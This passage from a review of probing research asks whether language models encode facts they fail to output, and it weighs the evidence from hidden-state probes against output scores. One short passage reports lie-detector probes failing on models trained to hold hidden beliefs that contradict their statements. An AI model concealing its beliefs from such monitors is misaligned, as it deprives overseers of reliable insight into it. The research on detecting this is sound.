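By contrast, adding the missing answer never raised the average K* when answers were scored by plain probability, and it lowered the average in some of the twelve comparisons. This is expected because an answer that does not appear in 1,000 draws almost always has a lower probability than the wrong answers that do.

These cases are the study's strongest evidence that a model can encode a fact and be practically unable to produce it. The probe is also unlikely to have relied only on how likely each answer was. Its positive training examples were answers the model readily gave, and its negative examples came from sampling that favors unusual text, so a probe using that shortcut would have favored likely answers and ranked the missing one lower.

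Another possible explanation is that the probe learned to favor the way Wikidata writes names, such as a full company name over a short one. This is harder to dismiss, because every positive training example matched the dataset's wording, and so did the answer that the researchers added. Most wrong candidates are also ordinary names, which limits how much this preference could help the probe. Adding wrong answers from Wikidata to the same lists would show whether it helped.

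### Choosing an answer with the probe

Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose the model's reply, as Orgad and colleagues had done with thirty answers per question. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly when each method picks one of the model's answers.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
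| Most frequent answer | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Most probable answer | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe's first choice | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Probe's first choice, correct answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the sampled answers | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

Using the probe to choose among a thousand answers per question raised accuracy by an average of 2.5 percentage points over the greedy answer, a relative increase of 12 percent. That is a small gain for so many answers, and choosing the most probable answer, which needs no probe, achieved almost half of it. Gekhman and colleagues did not include P(True) in this comparison, so the results do not show how much of the remaining gain an external score could have achieved.

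When the correct answer was always on the list, the probe's accuracy rose to 32 percent, a relative gain of 53 percent over the greedy answer. This setup can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the answer in advance. It is meant to show how much accuracy the model loses by never generating certain answers. The extra 8.3 points are close to the share of questions on which the probe gave its top rank to an answer the model hadn't generated.

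A perfect judge choosing only from the models' written answers would have been right 44.3 percent of the time, about 21 points more than the probe. The difference comes from questions where the models had written a correct answer but the probe chose a wrong one. The researchers point out that some of these correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since a model that names a thousand record labels will sometimes hit the right one without knowing the answer.

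Gemma had by far the largest gap in K, but the probe improved its accuracy least, by 4.4 percent. Llama had the smallest gap and gained 14.9 percent. K improves whenever a correct answer moves past any wrong one, even from 500th place to 100th, while accuracy improves only when a correct answer reaches first place. A large gap in K therefore doesn't guarantee that many correct answers can be recovered.

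### What the comparison leaves open

Gekhman and colleagues' definition of hidden knowledge requires an internal score to beat every external one. This is impossible to check in full, so they tested three external scores. They also tried asking the models to state their confidence as a number, which worked poorly. But their definition allows an external score to be any function of the output probabilities, including one trained on labeled examples. The probe was trained on 2,000 labeled questions, while P(True) used none. A fairer comparison would give an external score the same training, for example by fitting a classifier to all three external scores together. Villuri and colleagues found most of the hidden information in the logit margin, which is a reason to expect that better external scores would shrink the gap.

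The researchers also used only one phrasing of each question, although the definition averages over many. They asked for the name alone, so the models could not write out any reasoning before answering. A different wording or a few words of reasoning might have produced some of the missing answers. K also excludes related facts. A model could rank "Paris" first as the capital of France without representing that Paris is in France, and the researchers accept that knowledge might reasonably require both.

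The researchers attribute two of these limits, the single phrasing and the lack of larger models, to the amount of computation required. Testing another model requires sampling, grading and scoring 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions. Their results establish that the gap exists in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters but provide no information about how it changes with scale.

### Correct answers just below the top

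Another approach, which takes less computation, is to look at the tokens a model nearly chose. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, give the example of a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also gives a high probability to the correct answer, Olympia. They propose a measure called Hits@k, the share of questions for which the correct answer is among the k most probable tokens. For Llama-3-8B on questions from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, they report a score of 17.2 percent at k = 1 and 57.9 percent at k = 5. Their breakdown by subject popularity shows lower scores at k = 5, from 48.3 percent for the most popular subjects to 36.9 percent for the least popular.

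In Gekhman and colleagues' terms, all of this knowledge is external, because Hits@k uses only output probabilities. The two studies therefore describe different failures. "Olympia" ranks near the top of the model's output probabilities, so a slightly different way of choosing tokens could produce it, whereas "Volvo Buses" did not appear in a thousand attempts.

Hits@k is also a much weaker test of knowledge. It counts a hit whenever the right answer is among the model's top k guesses, even if nothing distinguishes it from the others. A model that spread its probability evenly over five cities would score a hit at k = 5 if one of them happened to be Olympia.

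The matching rule is also loose. Tao and colleagues count a token as correct if it shares three consecutive letters with the answer, so "the" would count as a hit for *The Lord of the Rings*. At k = 1, Hits@k is supposed to equal ordinary accuracy, but Llama-3-8B scores 17.2 percent, well above the 5.1 to 9.8 percent of DBpedia questions it answered correctly. At k = 100, chance matches must be common. The researchers defend the measure by noting that the gap appears in many domains and that Hits@k ranks models differently from accuracy, but chance matches could produce both patterns.

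The measure's looseness matters for the paper's claim that larger models don't necessarily store more facts. At k = 100, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B score almost the same on popular DBpedia subjects, at 90.5 and 92.1 percent. On popular books, the smaller model scores 67.8 percent and the larger one 44.2, which is surprising if the measure tracks stored facts. At k = 5, where chance matches are rarer, the larger model scores higher on DBpedia, at 57.8 percent to the smaller model's 48.3.

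A second experiment by Tao and colleagues is more convincing because it requires a complete correct answer. Their prompt allowed the models to reply "unsure", and they often did. The researchers removed that option from the probable tokens, took the best remaining token and let the model continue. On popular DBpedia subjects, Llama-3-70B's accuracy rose from 11.2 to 23.0 percent, while Mistral-7B's barely moved, from 16.5 to 16.7. Some models had evidently replied "unsure" when they could have produced the correct answer. These figures count the correct answers gained but not the wrong answers that also replaced "unsure".

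### Later tests on larger models

Several later studies closely resemble Gekhman and colleagues' experiment and use larger models, but none of those described here measures K. The one with the most similar questions is *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers. It tests Qwen3-32B and two Google models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro, on 1,000 questions about the same four relations and 1,000 from SimpleQA-Verified, a harder factual test. It compares each model's answers with thinking switched on and off, which changes how the model answers but not what it has stored.

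Thinking raised every model's chance of giving at least one right answer in k samples, for k up to 100, on both sets of questions, and nearly doubled it in some cases. It often helped more with many attempts than with one, so it did more than make an already likely answer come up sooner. It did not help more on questions that required several steps than on simple ones, although there were too few multi-step questions for a firm conclusion.

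Part of the benefit of thinking came from the extra computation alone. Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy on the four relations rose from 45.7 percent without thinking to 55.4 percent when the researchers replaced its thinking with repetitions of "Let me think." The rest of the benefit came mostly from recalling related facts. For example, the model gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. It answered correctly when the prompt contained facts from its own earlier thinking, including the names of the first nine kings, with the answer itself removed.

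Weaker models gained more from thinking, which the researchers take as a sign that these models have more hidden knowledge. That is plausible, but stronger models also answered more questions correctly without thinking, so they had less room to improve. Without a probe, the experiment cannot show whether the correct answer was readable from the hidden states before the thinking began. Calderon and colleagues also relied on model behavior to conclude that many factual errors in frontier models such as GPT-5 are failures of recall.

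The closest follow-up with a probe is *LUMOS*, by Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026). They studied OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public, so they could find subjects that appeared exactly once in that data. On multiple-choice questions about these subjects, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 54 percent, while a linear probe scored 84 percent. At 32 billion parameters, the model scored 68 percent and the probe again scored 84 percent. Ye and colleagues conclude that the gap narrows with scale.

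The direction of that change is more reliable than its size. The model would score 25 percent by guessing, but the probe's floor appears to be near 50 percent, since it scored between 51 and 64 percent on events that happened after the models' training. Ye and colleagues therefore compare how results rank across conditions instead of subtracting one score from the other. The probe also misses much of what the model knows. On frequently mentioned subjects, it scored 72 percent for the 32-billion-parameter model, whose own answers were right 92 percent of the time. With five worked examples in the prompt, the probe's score rose to 87 percent, still below the accuracy of the model's own answers.

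## The case that probes overstate what models know

When researchers measure the gap with a probe, they rely on a trained classifier, which can succeed for reasons that have little to do with what the model knows. Skeptics have tested several such reasons, and each explains part of the gap in at least some studies, though none accounts for every result.

### Learning the task instead of reading the answer

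A probe given enough labeled examples might learn a task by itself. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's hidden states distinguish nouns from verbs. The hidden states reveal the current word, so a probe could memorize that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb. It would score well even if the model represented nothing about grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. A control task keeps the same words and the same set of labels but gives each word a label at random. "Dog" might count as a verb wherever it appears, and "eat" as an adjective. These labels follow no rule, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

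selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe trained to identify 45 parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, a 2018 language model, scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, so its selectivity was 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network's accuracy on the real task reveals little about ELMo, because the network did nearly as well on meaningless labels.

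This result favors most of the research on the gap, which uses linear probes. Memorized words also help less when the test questions are new, as they were in Gekhman and colleagues' study. The problem is more serious when researchers compare layers or models. The linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). The first layer may therefore have scored higher only because its words are easier to memorize. Model size could have a similar effect. A hidden state holds 2,048 numbers in Qwen2.5-3B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, so a linear probe on the larger model has twice as many weights it can use to memorize.

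Control tasks have limits too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels, after its method scored 74 percent on them. Each random label depends only on the word, which the hidden states encode, so part of a control score may reflect the model rather than just the probe. Belinkov (2021) adds in *Probing Classifiers* that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence, such as truth.

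One solution is to compare each probe with a control whose labels are shuffled among examples that share an obvious shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would produce a right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The control probes therefore used labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

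### Information the model does not use

Even a selective probe shows only that the hidden states contain some information. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where one property of the sentences never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still read the property from the hidden states.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare a probe to a man who forecasts stock prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. The man's forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them and buys stocks according to his own bad predictions. Likewise, a probe could use information in a model's hidden states to produce right answers that the model itself doesn't use. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt three conditions for saying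 that a pattern in a model represents truth. The pattern must carry information about truth, the model must use it, and it must be possible for the pattern to be mistaken, but a probe's accuracy is evidence only for the first condition.

Researchers test whether a model uses some information by changing its hidden states and observing the output. Belinkov reviews evidence for and against models using the information that probes find. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's hidden states, and the model became better at matching verbs to their subjects. Elazar and colleagues found that removing grammatical information that probes could read easily did not always cause a large loss in performance. Removal can also make a model seem not to need information that it does use. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting a single direction doesn't test whether a model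 needs the information, because it may remain readable along other directions.

Some truth signals do affect what models write, since Li and colleagues and Marks and Tegmark both changed models' output by pushing hidden states along a truth direction. The objection is stronger against studies that only read the hidden states.

Goel and colleagues give the clearest example of a signal that is easy to detect but predicts little. Their probes detected planted arithmetic errors almost perfectly, but were near chance at predicting whether an error would make the final answer wrong, with an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.53.

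Goel and colleagues' probe detected errors reliably. Its AUROC stayed above 0.91 on kinds of error absent from its training data, such as off-by-one results, and changed by at most 0.003 when they put all versions of a problem in either the training data or the test data, never both. When they had models redo the corrupted step, the probe flagged an error in 32 to 39 percent of cases, down from 96 to 100 percent, but the final answers did not improve to match. They conclude that the error signal is not necessarily what causes the wrong answers.

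The experiment is good evidence against using an error detector to predict failure, but weaker evidence that the hidden states contain nothing about the outcome. The probe learned to separate clean problems from corrupted ones, so it gives almost every corrupted problem a high score, which leaves little variation for predicting failure. A probe trained directly on failures might do better. The models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and without thinking they solved only 23 to 31 percent of the problems even when there was no planted error, so there were few right answers for an error to change.

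### Features that resemble truth

A probe may also detect something that usually accompanies truth. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on LLaMA-30B and got similar results, with 81 to 83 percent accuracy on scientific facts, depending on the layer. They then tested the probes on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." Accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent, which is worse than guessing. When they added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 percent.

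The probes had apparently learned a feature that matched truth in the training statements but not in others. Levinstein and Herrmann list many candidates for this feature, including "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "true and easily verified online". Better data can rule out some of these but not all, because researchers need training statements with undisputed labels, and undisputed truths tend to be widely believed and easy to check.

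The label-free method of Burns and colleagues has a more basic problem. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that its training rule fits any yes-or-no feature of the questions equally well. Let h be 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 if it does not, and take a probe that gives

p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. This probe is therefore perfect by the method's standard, even though it detects animals. The proof shows only that such probes can exist, so the researchers also ran experiments to test whether training finds them.

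Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, whether movie reviews were positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The label-free probes' accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance, and many of them sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In a more natural version, the prompt mentioned that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. The researchers note that the probes may have detected only whether the word attributed to Alice matched the final word of the prompt.

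Probes trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the hidden states still contained the right answer. The label-free method had picked out a more prominent feature instead. This is strong evidence against label-free methods for finding knowledge, but much weaker evidence against gaps measured with labeled probes.

Probes trained on labeled data can also fail when a model speaks for someone else. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted their statements. Probes that detected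 lies told on instruction did much worse on these models. A probe's success on ordinary facts is therefore a poor guide to whether it will work on a model trained to conceal something.

### Dependence on familiar wording

When a probe fails on negated statements, either the probe or the model could be at fault. To tell which, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes on the altered statements as well as testing on them. If the model's hidden states still differ between true and false statements, a new probe should be able to detect the difference.

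In Llama 3.1 8B, a neural-network probe separated true from false negated statements as well as it did ordinary ones. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes had therefore probably learned the wrong feature when a better one was available, which partly answers their objection.

Other changes reduced the probes' accuracy more. Haller and colleagues added typos and stray punctuation, put sentences into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and translated them into French and Spanish. On the original statements, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell steadily as the text became less probable according to the model, and translation lowered it sharply even though the translated text was no less probable. The pattern appeared in all four model families they tested and was about as strong on exam questions that the model answered correctly, so a right answer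 does not guarantee a robust internal signal.

Some of this decline may come from the text itself. A typo in a name can make a statement hard for any reader to judge, and Haller and colleagues accept that not all of their changes are natural. Unfamiliar wording also weakened the outputs, and by more than it weakened the probes. The researchers summarize each decline as a slope, where a more negative number means a faster loss. For Llama 3.1 8B, the slope was −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the neural-network probe and −0.64 for P(True), the output measure.

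A gap measured on simple, well-formed statements could shrink or disappear on unusual ones, and more so in larger models. In the main comparison of neural-network probes, Llama 3.1 70B had the steepest decline of all the models, at −1.53, whereas P(True) became slightly more robust with size in the Llama series. This evidence comes from a single model family, but it is a reason to measure the gap with several wordings at each size.

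### Better confidence instead of more knowledge

A probe can also appear to know more than the model because its confidence is more realistic. In an example from *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), a model asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer gave "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20, while a linear probe favored "no". Earlier papers had compared such cases to lying. Liu and colleagues instead looked at how confident the model and the probe each were when they disagreed, and distinguished three kinds of disagreement.

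In confabulation, the model's answer is wrong and the probe has low confidence, so the probe reveals little beyond uncertainty. In "deception", the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence while the probe assigns high confidence to the right one. The term comes from earlier work and does not imply that the model intends to mislead. In heterogeneity, the probe is more accurate on some questions and the model's output is more accurate on others.

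They tested two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions with two options (SciQ) and true or false claims (CREAK). The table shows the percentage of right answers for GPT-J. The last column uses a weighted average of the probe's and the output's probabilities.

| Test | Model's output | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
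| SciQ | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

On BoolQ and SciQ, the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and the two rarely contradicted each other with high confidence. Only CREAK produced many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many errors there. Combining the output with the probe beat the probe alone in four of the six pairings of model and test, so the output held some information that the probe had missed.

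Training also explains part of the probe's lead, because the probe learned from labeled examples and the model answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, its outputs beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe kept a lead of 1.7 points on BoolQ. Training on labels can therefore improve a model's outputs by more than the probe's original lead. Because that training changes the model, the result does not show that the original outputs contained the answers.

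However, calibration cannot explain the gaps that Gekhman and colleagues found. Their measure K depends only on the order of the answers, and rescaling a score to make its confidence more realistic doesn't change that order. Calibration also doesn't explain the large difference on CREAK, where GPT-J's outputs were no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues, who used one prompt format per experiment, think a better prompt would probably change this result. A constant bias toward "true" or "false" could also produce it, even if the model's scores separated the claims well.

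### Difficulty that any model could see

If a probe that predicts a model's mistakes only detects which questions are hard, a probe trained on another model's hidden states should work just as well. *Masked by Consensus* tests this. Suppose the researchers grade Llama's answers to a set of questions. They train one probe to predict the grades from Llama's hidden state at the end of each question, and others to predict them from the hidden states of Gemma, Qwen or a model built to represent the meaning of texts. If Llama has private information about whether it will succeed, the probe trained on its own hidden states should do best.

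The study used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, three sets of factual questions and two sets of math problems. On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave no consistent advantage. On factual questions, probes on Gemma's own hidden states beat the best rival by about 0.02 AUROC, while the other two models' probes tied with the best rival or fell slightly behind. No model had an advantage in math.

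Gemma and Llama both succeeded or both failed on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of math problems. A probe on Gemma's hidden states could therefore predict whether Llama answered correctly by predicting whether Gemma did. To rule this out, the researchers tested the probes only on questions where one model succeeded and the other failed. They trained the probes on all the questions, because a probe trained only on that subset could have learned to predict the other model's success and reverse it.

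On these questions, own-state probes scored higher in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC. In math, the difference ranged from −0.060 to +0.012, with no reliable advantage. The researchers suggest that success on a factual question depends on what a particular model can retrieve from memory, whereas the difficulty of a math problem depends mostly on the problem itself. The advantage on factual questions was close to zero in the early layers and grew in later ones, which fits this explanation.

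The advantage is real but very small. The study's headline figure means that the own-state probe closed about 5 percent of the remaining distance to a perfect score. That figure and the differences in AUROC imply that these probes scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disputed questions, averaged over layers. A check on Qwen3-32B found similar leads on two of the three factual datasets and none on the third, which gives no sign that the private signal is stronger in a bigger model.

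These probes were applied to the question before the model had answered, so the study is about predicting whether the model will succeed. It does not test whether hidden states rank "Blaenavon" above "Caerleon" when both are candidate answers. The objection is therefore much stronger against error signals than against Gekhman and colleagues' evidence of hidden knowledge, which is based on ranking answers to the same question.

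### Controls for a claim of hidden knowledge

To show that a model holds an answer it does not give, researchers should compare right and wrong answers to the same question. The wrong answers should be tempting and written in the same style as the right ones. The probe should be simple, be tested on questions it was not trained on, and do far better on real labels than on random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internal workings, still recommends this random-label baseline. The probe's ranking of the answers should also hold up under negation and rewording. For a fair comparison, researchers should test the model's output with several prompts and a score fitted to the same labeled examples as the probe.

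Other claims need other controls. To show that a model has special access to its own errors, researchers should compare a probe on that model with probes on other models, using questions on which the models disagree. This comparison is irrelevant to whether a model stores a fact, since Gemma can store the maker of the Volvo B58 whether or not Llama does. To show that information in the hidden states affects what the model writes, researchers have to change those states and compare the effect on the output with the effect of a change in a random direction.

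Researchers have to repeat these checks at every model size to support a claim about scale. The longer hidden states of larger models give a probe more room to memorize, and a prompt that works for a large model may fail with a small one. Either difference could make the gap appear to widen or narrow when the models' knowledge had changed in some other way.

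## Where the answer is lost before the output

Believers in hidden knowledge and skeptics agree that probes often find a right answer where a model gives a wrong one. They disagree about whether finding it requires looking inside the model. The right answer may already show in the output scores, in which case the model fails only when it turns those scores into a word. Or it may show only in the hidden states. Villuri and colleagues make the best case that it shows in the output scores, while Park and colleagues argue that the right answer and the chosen answer lie along separate directions in the hidden states.

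### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues built a task with unambiguous one-word answers. They took 30 patterns of logical deduction, each written out in 20 subject areas, for a total of 600 sets of premises, each with a valid conclusion. They then made an invalid version of each conclusion by changing one thing, usually reversing a claim or swapping two names. The model reads the premises and one conclusion, and must answer YES if the conclusion follows and NO if it doesn't.

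Qwen3-0.6B, an Alibaba model with 600 million parameters, answered YES all 1,200 times and was right half the time. A linear probe, always tested on a pattern of deduction it had not been trained on, reached an AUROC of 0.96 and an accuracy of 90 percent. On these figures alone, the gap between what the model knows and what it says is 40 points.

The researchers then examined the step between the hidden state and the answer. The logit margin is itself a weighted sum of the final hidden state:

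m = u·h

Here h is the final hidden state and u is the readout's weights for YES minus its weights for NO. The margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.89, without any training for that task, so the output scores already contained most of what the probe found. The model still answered YES every time because every margin was above zero, by 4.6 standard deviations on average.

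Six invented margins show how a model can rank conclusions well and answer badly.

| Conclusion | Margin | Answer with threshold 0 | Answer with threshold 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 4.1 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 3.6 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 3.0 | YES (wrong) | YES (wrong) |
| Valid | 2.8 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 2.2 | YES (wrong) | NO |
| Invalid | 1.5 | YES (wrong) | NO |

Eight of the nine pairings of a valid conclusion with an invalid one are in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. With the usual threshold of zero, the model gets three of the six conclusions right. Moving the threshold to 2.5 raises that to five without changing the order of the margins. The remaining mistake is in the ranking, so no threshold can fix it without causing another.

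Villuri and colleagues applied the same correction to the real model. They chose one threshold using 29 patterns, tested it on the thirtieth, and repeated this for every pattern. Accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent, which cut the gap with the probe from 40 points to 9. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and requires no labeled examples, only the knowledge that half the conclusions are valid.

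Part of this signal has little to do with logic. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe still scored 0.82, apparently because many invalid conclusions sound odd. The premises mattered most when the two conclusions used the same words in different roles. In those cases, the probe scored 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them.

### Three ways to fail

Villuri and colleagues compare the margin with a probe to distinguish three conditions a model can be in when its answers reveal nothing about what it knows.

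| Condition | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC | What would recover the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A different threshold |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Access to hidden states |
| Absent | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Neither of these |

Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated on the logic task, with a small concealed remainder of 0.08 AUROC. To test whether the threshold also explains why models are sensitive to wording, the researchers varied the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options in five models. Across 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the margins moved away from zero in either direction (a rank correlation of −0.93). The margins' ranking of the conclusions changed much less.

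Another 30 combinations used arbitrary labels, such as "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't. In one of these, the margin's AUROC in a 4-billion-parameter model fell to 0.03, so it ranked almost every pair backwards. This result fits none of the three conditions. The output scores contain nearly all the information, but with the wrong sign. Moving the threshold cannot fix that, but someone with a few labeled examples could reverse the ranking.

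Worked examples in the prompt mostly have the same effect as the new threshold. Four examples moved Qwen3-0.6B's average margin from 4.6 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero and raised its accuracy to about 81 percent, while the AUROC barely changed, from 0.88 to 0.89. Letting the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy to 90 percent, higher than any threshold achieved, so reasoning probably adds information instead of only moving the margins.

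The excess of YES answers also predates post-training. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B, trained only to predict text, answered YES nearly every time, with margins 2.6 standard deviations too high. This counts against the researchers' conjecture that post-training makes a model's answers diverge from its internal computation, at least for this failure.

### Where a new threshold is not enough

Invalid conclusions can sound odd, so Villuri and colleagues designed a second task without that clue. An ant follows a list of moves on a grid, and the model must say whether a proposed final position is right. Every wrong position is the true end point of another route, so the model can't identify it from the position alone. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On routes of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so there was almost no answer to recover.

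On maze routes of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70, where guessing would score 0.5. The margin's gain over guessing was therefore less than half of the probe's, compared with more than four-fifths on the logic task. The researchers describe the maze result as a smaller version of the logic result, but on the maze, which had the stricter control, most of the readable signal was missing from the output scores.

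Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, tested the threshold idea on logic problems with three possible answers, "true", "false" and "unknown". Qwen3.5-9B chose "unknown" for 999 of 1,000 problems. In one example where the right answer was "true", its scores were −5.89 for "true", −6.18 for "false" and −3.49 for "unknown". The researchers then added 3.25 to every "true" score and 1.55 to every "false" score in the test, which gave "true" the highest score in that example, at −2.64.

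The researchers chose the two numbers without using any labels, so that the three answers came up about equally often on a separate set of problems. Accuracy rose from 33 to 60 percent, and as few as 25 problems were enough for most of that gain. If the researchers had shuffled the corrected answers among the problems, accuracy would have fallen back to about a third, so the improvement did not come merely from using each answer equally often. A probe scored 83 percent on the same problems, so the correction recovered only a little over half of the probe's advantage. The correction also helped a Llama and an OLMo model, but did not reliably help two models from the older Pythia family.

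Yan and colleagues also found that accuracy is lost after the hidden state. Qwen3.5-9B was right 57 percent of the time when they compared only the scores for the answer words at the point where the answer begins. Accuracy dropped to 33 percent when they added up the scores for the complete answer, including the closing tag. A researcher who scores whole answers may therefore report a gap that the scoring method created.

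Counting is a clearer case of a readout missing information. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, asked Qwen3-8B how many times something appeared in a passage. Even when it could choose only among nine digits, the model was right 14 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. Probes on the hidden states of the counted words recovered the number almost perfectly.

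Garcia then retrained only the readout weights for the nine digits, and accuracy rose to 61 percent. This amounts to fitting a new linear classifier to the final hidden state, so that state must have held much of the count in a form the original weights did not decode. But the retrained model was never right when it was free to write any token. Retraining part of the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, gave 83 percent accuracy with the same freedom. Some of the count had apparently never reached the position where the model writes its answer, a loss that occurs before the chain in Villuri and colleagues' analysis begins.

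In forecasting, the gap looks more like a miscalibrated threshold, because when Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe on an 8-billion-parameter forecaster, the probe improved only the calibration of the model's stated confidence, not the ranking of its forecasts.

Goel and colleagues' probe detected planted arithmetic errors almost perfectly, while none of the measures they show of the model's uncertainty about the tokens it wrote exceeded 0.70. This gap may not be concealment, because a model can be certain of its next token while its scores still distinguish a correct earlier step from a wrong one. To test whether they do, researchers would have to ask the model directly whether the step was right and record the margin between YES and NO.

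### Clues in the visible answer

Many probing studies let the model write freely and then train a probe to predict whether the answer is correct. Villuri and colleagues tried this too, asking models to write a conclusion instead of judging one. For comparison, they trained a classifier on ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, its format and whether it was complete.

When an answer counted as correct if it contained the right keywords, the ten features did about as well as the probes on hidden states, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.86. When two other language models judged correctness instead, the features did clearly better, with 0.95 against 0.82 for a 4-billion-parameter model. Adding the hidden states to the features did not help. The models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, so a classifier could spot wrong answers from their appearance alone.

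The labels were also a problem. Judges applying the strict standard accepted 5.5 percent of the answers, while keyword matching had accepted 15.7 percent. Because keywords are a visible feature, a probe that detects them can appear to detect correctness.

These results show that a probe's success on long answers means little until someone has tried predicting correctness from the visible text alone. The researchers acknowledge that the hidden states may still contain information about correctness. This objection to probes is weaker for short answers. "Caerleon" and "Blaenavon" are both complete, one-word place names, so neither length nor format reveals which of them became a World Heritage Site.

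### Separate directions for right and chosen answers

Park and colleagues trained two probes on the same hidden states. The knowledge probe predicts which option in a multiple-choice question is correct, and the prediction probe predicts which option the model will choose. If the model always used the information about the correct answer in its hidden states, the two probes would predict the same option.

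On TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly 56.7 percent of the time and its knowledge probe scored 19.6 points higher, a gap similar to Qwen2.5-7B's. Both models' gaps were nearly zero on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. The largest gap, 29.3 points, was Llama's on BBQ-Age, a test of stereotypes about age.

The researchers tried to rule out a fixed preference for one option, such as A. They tested 32 prompt formats, kept the one that made the model use the options most evenly, and showed the model each question with its options in several orders. These steps remove much of the bias that dominates Villuri and colleagues' results, so a fixed preference is unlikely to explain the gap that remains on TruthfulQA.

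They then compared the directions that the two probes use. The angle between them can range from 0 degrees, when both probes read the same directions, to 90, when they read entirely different ones. The average angle was 60 to 80 degrees in the middle layers and rose to nearly 90 in the late layers. In Llama, the knowledge probe and the model also disagreed more on tests with larger angles. In Qwen, this trend was weaker and could have been due to chance.

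Large angles are weaker evidence of a separation than they seem. A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, and two random sets of directions in it are about 89 degrees apart. A readout can also work well at a large angle. In Villuri and colleagues' logic task, the readout direction was about 79 degrees from the line between the average valid and the average invalid hidden state, and the margin still scored 0.89. Park and colleagues found that the signals along their two sets of directions remained correlated.

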